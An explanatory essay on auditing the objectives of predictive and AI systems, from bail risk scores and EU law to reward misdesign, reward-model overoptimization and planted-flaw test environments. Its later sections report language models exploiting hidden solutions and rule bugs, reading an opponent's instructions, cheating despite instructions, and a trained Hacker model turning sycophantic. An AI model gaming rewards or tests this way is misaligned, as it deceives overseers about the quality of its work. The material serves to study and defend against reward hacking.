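*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that a review of one large class of systems should start from the assumption that the system should not be deployed. These systems use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, and someone then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. Risk scores for bail are an example. The class does not include software that applies fixed eligibility rules for welfare or models that predict where crimes will happen.

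Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 potential applications of this kind. They chose eight to study closely because the decisions were important and the systems were widely used and sufficiently documented. The eight include systems for bail, child-abuse investigations, hiring, loans and life insurance. Wang and colleagues then went through the steps of building such a system and drew up seven objections.

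| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move, which extra teaching would not prevent |
| The target differs from what people care about | A court wants to know about future crimes, but the model predicts arrests |
| The training data do not match the place of use | In some places that use a certain bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
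| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two inputs did about as well as a commercial bail tool with 137 |
| Adjusting the algorithm cannot remove unfairness between groups | If two groups have different rates of arrest, a score cannot satisfy every common definition of fairness |
| A proper appeals process is expensive | Explaining and reviewing decisions uses up much of the time that automation was meant to save |
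| People adapt to the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their own |

*Against Predictive Optimization* applies seven objections to eight systems and reports some evidence for all 56 combinations. It rates the evidence as only partial in 34 of them, including all seven for the life-insurance system, meaning that the evidence comes from a similar system or from the paper's own analysis. It attributes this partly to companies' secrecy, which is plausible. But the objections were drawn from past controversies, so it is not surprising that they fit well-known systems. Applying them to systems that nobody had yet criticized would be a harder test.

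The objection about fairness is partly mathematical. Suppose a bail score is either high or low, and in each of two groups, 60 percent of people with a high score and 20 percent of people with a low score are later arrested. In the first group, 50 of 100 people have a high score. Of the 60 people who are not arrested, 20 had a high score, which is 33 percent. In the second group, only 25 of 100 people have a high score. Of the 70 who are not arrested, 10 had a high score, which is 14 percent. People with a high score are arrested at the same rate in both groups, but people who are not arrested are more than twice as likely to have a high score if they are in the first group.

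The news organization ProPublica objected that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that COMPAS met a different standard, which requires the same score to mean the same risk in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show that auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. An organization should therefore choose and defend its criterion before it measures anything.

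Wang and colleagues want developers to justify each system of this kind by answering 27 questions, instead of leaving critics to prove harm after each launch. They do not conclude that every such system is illegitimate. They would demand more justification when a government makes the decision, when the consequences are severe, when people can't go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. An advertisement for holidays would need little. The 2023 draft calls this kind of decision-making "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract published in 2024 says that it fails "on its own terms".

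### The case for predicting anyway

Wang and colleagues respond to one of the best-known opposing arguments, an earlier claim by Kleinberg and colleagues that many policy problems need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, needs a weather forecast but no theory of how umbrellas affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real application of this kind. Bail differs from the umbrella case because setting it higher can itself make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

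Johnson and Zhang compared predictions with the rules that officials would otherwise write. Officials often choose categories by intuition and never test whether they work, and an organized group such as veterans can lobby to have its own category added. Wang and colleagues call this argument insightful but reply that governments could test their rules, and that a simple formula is often about as accurate as machine learning. The comparison with alternatives seems to be the central issue, because a mismatch between the target and the goal counts against a system only if the alternative has a smaller mismatch. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm.

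Evidence from actual use is mixed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all four critics, describes a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising program raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of a Wisconsin system that warns schools about likely dropouts suggested weak or no effects. The Georgia trial tested the program as a whole, so the advice may have contributed more than the predictions. The paper recommends evaluating a prediction together with the decisions and help that follow from it, and comparing the whole program with other uses of the money.

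One such use is to help more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider an agency that wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can screen a share α. The value of its model is the share of the worst-off that it finds:

V = P(predicted outcome in the lowest α | true outcome in the lowest β)

Suppose outcomes and errors follow normal distributions, and the agency wants to find the worst-off 20 percent of the population. If it can screen 20 percent and its model explains 25 percent of the variation in outcomes, the formula gives a V of 44 percent. A model that explains 45 percent of the variation would raise V to 54 percent, while screening 40 percent of the population with the old model would raise it to 69 percent. The extra screening raises V by about 2.4 times as much as the better model does, so it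 is the better choice unless it costs more than 2.4 times as much.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Better prediction matters most when a model explains almost none of the variation or almost all of it. Reviewers who look only at the target would miss the choice between improving prediction and adding program places, because the number of places is not part of what the model optimizes.

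When places must stay scarce and nobody can predict well who will benefit, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Those using the lottery would give up whatever useful information the predictions contain, but they would be honest about how little that may be.

### Participation by affected people

An audit needs an ideal target, and the people a system affects can help define it because they often know things that its designers do not. The clinicians' list of conditions made the triage audit possible. But clinicians are the index's users, and patients who wait too long might have added other items, such as symptoms that they struggle to get staff to take seriously.

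Patients have taken part in other reviews. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a health plan whose ethics program formed a committee of patients, care providers, employers and policymakers. The committee wrote a framework for using and buying algorithms, then revised it to make it practical. According to the playbook, such involvement builds trust and transparency, though the playbook does not mention any algorithm the committee changed. In another case, researchers examined child-welfare algorithms through workshops with front-line workers and affected families.

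The UK's liver scheme is better evidence of what affected people can contribute. A patient group warned about the five-year limit in advance and correctly identified the main omission, but the scheme kept the limit. Consultation can therefore reveal what an objective leaves out without leading to any change in it.

Participation also takes time. One developer in the study by Lawless and colleagues said "the sheer number of stakeholders" had made a project especially challenging. Wang and colleagues point out that real deliberation reduces the savings that developers advertise. This is a fair reason to reserve the most thorough consultation for the most serious decisions.

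Choosing who sits on the committee is harder. Lobbying can distort its membership, just as it can distort an official's list of categories, because organized groups can more easily send someone. When a label misses people's needs because they rarely see a doctor, those people are also unlikely to attend meetings at a hospital. A designer can partly compensate by looking for people missing from the data and paying them for their time.

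The simplest test for token consultation is whether the people consulted can stop or delay anything. A Reward Report would show whether they can, because it records who has a say in the specification and can authorize a named group to demand an audit.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation. Under Annex IV of the Act, as adopted, this must include "what the system is designed to optimise for", the main design choices and the reasons for them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so the developer of an AI replacement for the Emergency Severity Index would have to document the system's objective.

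This duty does not set a standard for a good target. The developer of the hospital cost algorithm could have complied by truthfully writing that it was designed to predict costs. To learn anything important from that statement, a regulator would also have had to ask what hospitals used the predictions for.

The 2024 text also requires some organizations to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks to them, and plan what to do if harm occurs. This is similar to the playbook's step of listing the people affected by a difference in targets, but the 2024 text does not require anyone to measure that difference.

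The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only gained time. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so the documentation duties may be challenged again before they take effect.

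A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires online platforms that use recommender systems to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters that determine what they recommend, and why some matter more than others. These explanations may not reveal the objective. For example, a platform might disclose that its recommendations depend on what someone has watched without making clear that it trained the model to increase viewing time.

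New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires independent bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by staff of a company that performs these audits, describes criteria that concern disparate impact, which roughly means that a tool selects some groups less often than others. The law does not require auditors to review a tool's objective, so a tool that ranks salespeople by predicted sales could pass such an audit even if it ignored how they treat customers and colleagues.

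Lam and colleagues also complain that auditors have no agreed procedures and that confidentiality agreements keep most results from the public. They propose audits modelled on financial ones, with public criteria, accredited auditors, published results and a clear verdict. They distinguish these audits from impact assessments, which can end in an open list of risks.

An auditor can verify that the developer has named the ideal target, explained how the actual target differs from it, and measured the gap for each affected group, but can't conclusively verify that the target is the right one. A law could require these three steps without deciding what every system should optimize.

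### Whether audits change anything

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022 and also looked at audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They found it fairly uncommon for an audit to lead to consequences such as a redesign, a recall or a new policy. Auditors from outside a company often can't get the information they need and may face retaliation when they publish.

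The academic sample came from computing conferences and left out general journals such as *Science*. It therefore missed the hospital cost study, which prompted responses from regulators and the manufacturer. Audits in prominent journals probably have more effect than the average conference paper, so the sample may understate what the best audits achieve.

Some products have changed after outside scrutiny. In 2017 the health-records company Epic released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before an outside study in 2021 found a score of 0.63. The model had missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. After the study and a series of news reports, Epic stopped selling this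 version. Wang and colleagues also describe how Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after critics reported racial bias in a similar one in Pennsylvania.

These cases don't show how much of the effect came from the audit and how much from the publicity around it, and nobody compared the audited products with similar unaudited ones. The systems were also either already in use or similar to one that had been criticized. A successful review before launch is harder to observe because the faulty system is never released. Organizations could make such reviews visible by publishing the objectives they rejected and why.

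## Testing an objective by optimizing against it

A written review of an objective finds only the flaws that reviewers notice. Designers can also calculate how the objective would score particular outcomes, or run an optimizer on it in a simulation and observe what the optimizer does.

### Driving rewards that score a crash above staying parked

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for a reward function, most of which need no training run. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 published studies of reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of the rewards closely.

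One check takes two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way and calculates which scores higher. Here, one car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those scored the crash higher, though one of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. One of these rewards added 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted only 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. On a one-kilometre route, the crash scored 501 and staying parked scored 0.

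The other two rewards ranked a successful trip first, staying parked second and a crash last. But a reward can have the right order and still make crashes far too cheap. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated each reward's indifference point, the mixture of successes and crashes that scores the same as never driving. If G is the total reward for a trip and p is the share of trips that succeed, this is the p that satisfies

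G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

One of the two rewards was for crossing a junction, a path of about 20 metres. A success scored 0.8, staying parked until time ran out scored −1, and a crash halfway scored −10.1. Driving and staying parked therefore score the same when p, the success rate, is about 83 percent. That is five successes for every crash, or one crash every 110 metres. A car that crashed slightly less often would score better than one that never moved.

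The stricter of the two rewards had its indifference point at one crash every 1.02 kilometres, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. For the junction reward to meet even those drivers' standard, its crash penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000. The comparison is rough because junctions are more dangerous per kilometre than open road, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

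A huge penalty for crashing could teach a beginner never to move. Knox and colleagues say training can avoid this by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it gradually to its true value. This seems right, because a temporary aid to learning can be lenient as long as the final objective reflects how bad a crash is.

Other checks concern how the designers chose the reward. At least 13 of the 19 studies rewarded driving habits as well as outcomes. One penalized every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. This fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train for longer with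 the final reward. If so, the car that people use comes from a stronger optimizer than the one used to test the reward.

### The distortion index

Comparing outcomes works less well when an objective draws effort from one quality to another without causing a single obvious failure, such as a crash. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers paid for measured performance shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. For example, a teacher paid by test results has a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity.

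Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI systems. Let w be the true weight of some quality and r its weight in the score, which is zero if the score misses it. Let λ, between 0 and 1, represent how far the score drives the system's behaviour, with the true objective driving the rest. The system then behaves as if the quality had the effective weight

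λr + (1 − λ)w

The distortion index is this effective weight divided by the true weight w.

Suppose a chatbot's answers should be pleasant, accurate and open about uncertainty, and each quality has a true weight of 1. The score gives pleasantness a weight of 2 and accuracy 0.5, and it ignores openness. With λ at 0.6, the effective weights are 1.6, 0.7 and 0.4. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the system does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

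| Quality | Weight in the score | Distortion index | Share of effort | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2 | 1.6 | 80% | 33% |
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.7 | 15% | 33% |
| Open about uncertainty | 0 | 0.4 | 5% | 33% |

Total quality is 13 percent lower than with an equal split. Accuracy gets less than half of its ideal share even though the score measures it.

A measured quality with an index above 1 doesn't always get more effort than it should, contrary to what Wang and Huang state. If the three indices were 1.6, 1.1 and 0.4, the middle quality would get 31 percent of the effort, slightly less than its ideal third, because so much goes to the first. An auditor should therefore compare the indices with each other, or calculate the whole split, instead of checking each one against 1.

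An auditor can often calculate r directly by measuring how a reward model's score changes when an answer becomes slightly more accurate or more pleasant. Experts or users can supply the true weights. Estimating λ is harder because it requires comparing a system's behavior with and without evaluation, and some models can detect a test. Wang and Huang have not yet tested the index's predictions in experiments.

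The index also depends on a list of qualities, so it can show how badly an objective treats a known quality but can't reveal one that nobody listed. If nobody had thought of openness about uncertainty, the auditor would have calculated 1.6 for pleasantness and 0.7 for accuracy, and couldn't have told from those numbers that a third quality was missing.

Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities that evaluators cover shrinks towards zero. Evaluators could instead score only the final result, which would reflect all the interactions at once. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives feedback on just one dimension, but this is unconvincing because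 the true objective in their own model is also a single number, a weighted sum of every quality. A single score can cover many qualities as long as it changes when each of them changes.

### Why a weak optimizer can pass a flawed objective

Designers can look for unlisted flaws in an objective by having an optimizer pursue it in a safe setting. The result depends heavily on how strong the optimizer is.

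Suppose one in 10,000 answers from a language model exploits a flaw in the scoring and gets the highest possible score. If a tester generates 10 answers and keeps the best, an exploit will turn up in about 0.1 percent of trials. If the tester generates 60,000, one will turn up in 99.8 percent. The same objective would almost always pass the first test and fail the second.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the damage grows with the strength of optimization. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of the raters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers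 and keeps the one with the highest score.

At first the true score rose along with the proxy. Then it fell while the proxy kept rising, which is over-optimization. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from the original ones. The gain in true score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α reflects how useful the proxy is initially, and β reflects how quickly its flaws outweigh that usefulness. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

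With α at 1 and β at 0.3 (invented values, but the formula is the real one), the gains are as follows.

| Answers generated (n) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 0.16 |

A tester who stopped at 43 would have no reason to worry. But the curve is smooth, so a series of increasingly strong trials can give some warning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization.

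In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained neural networks of very different sizes on them. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of these five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size rather than gradually.

One of the four was a highway simulation like the one Laidlaw and colleagues later used, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes. Small networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little, but larger networks blocked the ramp. Someone who tested the reward only with small networks would have approved it, and would not have predicted the change by extrapolating from the results.

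Pan and colleagues also kept the network size fixed and let a traffic controller choose its acceleration more precisely. The proxy stayed about the same while the true reward fell. They tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how much each one's actions differed from those of a small, trusted network. Every detector they tried was close to chance, or worse, on at least one task.

Gao and colleagues found that the language model's size had less effect, though they tested only two sizes. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its highest true score at almost the same distance from its starting point as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and true scores was about the same. What the weaker system can already do may also matter. Both language models could probably write the kinds of answers that the reward model scored too highly, whereas Pan and colleagues' small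 networks may have been unable to carry out the exploit. If so, a tester should worry most about a new model that can do something its predecessors couldn't.

### How much optimization the data can support

As a proxy is optimized, the true reward can rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. If a proxy is too high by the same amount for every answer, it ranks the answers correctly and more optimization does no harm. Optimization does harm when the proxy's errors favour the answers that the optimizer is moving towards.

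When the proxy is a reward model, more human comparisons should reduce those errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much more optimization the extra data allows. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the original model, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The reason for the logarithm is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data says nothing about the quality of any others. In their theoretical model, the true scores of answers follow a normal distribution, so even someone who knew exactly which of the 2M answers was best would gain only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. For 600 comparisons this ceiling is about 3.8, and for 300,000 it is about 5.2. Five hundred times as much data raises it by only 37 percent.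 (This assumes that every answer is relevant to every prompt. If fewer are, the ceilings are lower.)

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. Their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A √log M curve explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best true score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxies, a log M curve fit about as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the diminishing returns.

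Under the theory, K should also grow with log M. For best-of-n, a developer who wants to choose among ten times as many answers should first collect about ten times as many comparisons. The theory doesn't give a safe starting number, because that depends on how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to another, which is hard to know. Both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues used a reward model as the ground truth, so neither measures the harm from human raters' mistakes.

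### Planting flaws to test the tester

If a trial finds no exploit, the objective may be sound, or the optimizer may have failed to find the flaw. Planting flaws in the objective can help show which. If the optimizer misses the planted flaws, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that the objective is sound.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* is meant to compare language models, but it also provides suitable material for this kind of test. The researchers gave the player in each of 21 text games access to a simulated file system with one or more flaws. They knew where each flaw was, so a program could record every use of it without a human or AI judge. Each of the 12 models tested played every game in five runs of three consecutive rounds.

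| Planted flaw | Example | Games | Runs in which models used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | A file contains the answer | 13 | 12.7% |
| Bug in the rules | Wordle accepts a short guess and fills in the missing letters correctly | 5 | 34.8% |
| Opponent's instructions | A file reveals what the opponent has been told | 8 | 17.5% |
| Access to the opponent | The opponent sees whatever the player writes in a file | 8 | 3.8% |

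(The five games with a bug are among the 13 with a hidden solution.)

Given these averages, a few clean runs prove little. If each run independently had the average chance of using the flaw, five runs would miss a bug in the rules 12 percent of the time and the file that gives access to the opponent 82 percent of the time.

A tester should also use more than one model. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60 percent of runs, while five of the other models never did. Most models used the flaws more often in harder versions of a game. In a separate test, three models played ten consecutive rounds of Wordle with memory of earlier ones. They often played several rounds before first using the hidden solution, and then almost always used it again. A short, easy trial could therefore miss a flaw that models would routinely exploit in longer use.

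Telling the models not to cheat made them exploit flaws less but did not stop them entirely. Someone testing an objective would instead want to ask the model to look for exploits.

A model may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. This is a serious problem when measuring a model's willingness to cheat. It matters less when testing an objective, because a flaw that a model can trigger by accident still needs fixing.

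A more direct approach is to train an attacker, as in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026). One model, the Hacker, learns to find weaknesses in a reward model that stays fixed. A second model, the Auditor, learns to recognize the resulting exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An Auditor trained on one type of task also helped suppress exploits in others, which is encouraging because nobody can train one on every type of exploit in advance.

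But a Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, although its training had not rewarded this. A copy of a model that has learned to attack an objective should therefore probably not be used in a product.

### Optimization models that give the right answer for the wrong reason

A trial can also mislead because it shows only what affects the best solution in that case. This has become a practical problem now that language models turn written descriptions of business problems into mathematical optimization models. Researchers usually check these models by solving them on one set of data and comparing the best value with a known answer.

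Suppose a factory has 100 hours of labour and 500 kilograms of steel, and the AI leaves out the limit on steel. If the most profitable plan uses all the labour but only 300 kilograms of steel, the faulty version gives the same plan and the same profit as the correct one. The error appears only when steel runs short. A cost missing from the objective, such as overtime pay, can stay hidden in the same way if the test data never require overtime.

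In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 6,292 optimization models written by 13 AI systems. Depending on the system, up to 31.1 percent of the optimization models that produced the right value still contained a structural error.

The tool, also called OptArgus, compares the written description with the mathematics and the code. A coordinating AI agent sends each case to specialist agents for the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code. The objective specialist checks, among other things, whether the formula has the right terms and whether it maximizes what it should. The tool combines the findings into a short report, or reports nothing if it finds no error.

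Li and colleagues compared it with a single AI agent that did all the checking at once.

| Test | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct optimization models on which it raised no alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Planted errors whose exact type it named first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Detection of real errors (F1 score) | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| Detection of real errors in the objective (F1 score) | 0.404 | 0.541 |

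The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most errors and raises few false alarms. OptArgus is clearly better than the single agent, but it still misses too many errors to replace an expert. There were only 92 errors in the objective among the 6,292 optimization models, so the last row is based on few cases.

OptArgus treats the written description as correct, so if a factory manager forgets to mention that the night shift is dangerous, an optimization model that leaves out the danger still matches the description and passes.

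### Flaws that appear only during training

Developers can combine all these tests before training starts and still miss a great deal. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training groups of AI agents by reinforcement learning. The developers checked their training environments beforehand, but write that "the real test came during training", as increasingly capable agents tried to raise their reward. They kept auditing the environments using records of what the agents did, and made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments.

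Several of the faults were in widely available environments. One environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the official fix in the project's history. Some faults did not reward cheating. One set of tasks included problems with no problem statement, and another lacked programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

The figures don't show how many faults the first check caught, so they don't measure how well it worked. But the agents were the strongest optimizers available, and they grew stronger as training went on. A test before launch can only use the optimizers that exist at the time, which is a good reason to repeat it whenever the system becomes more capable.
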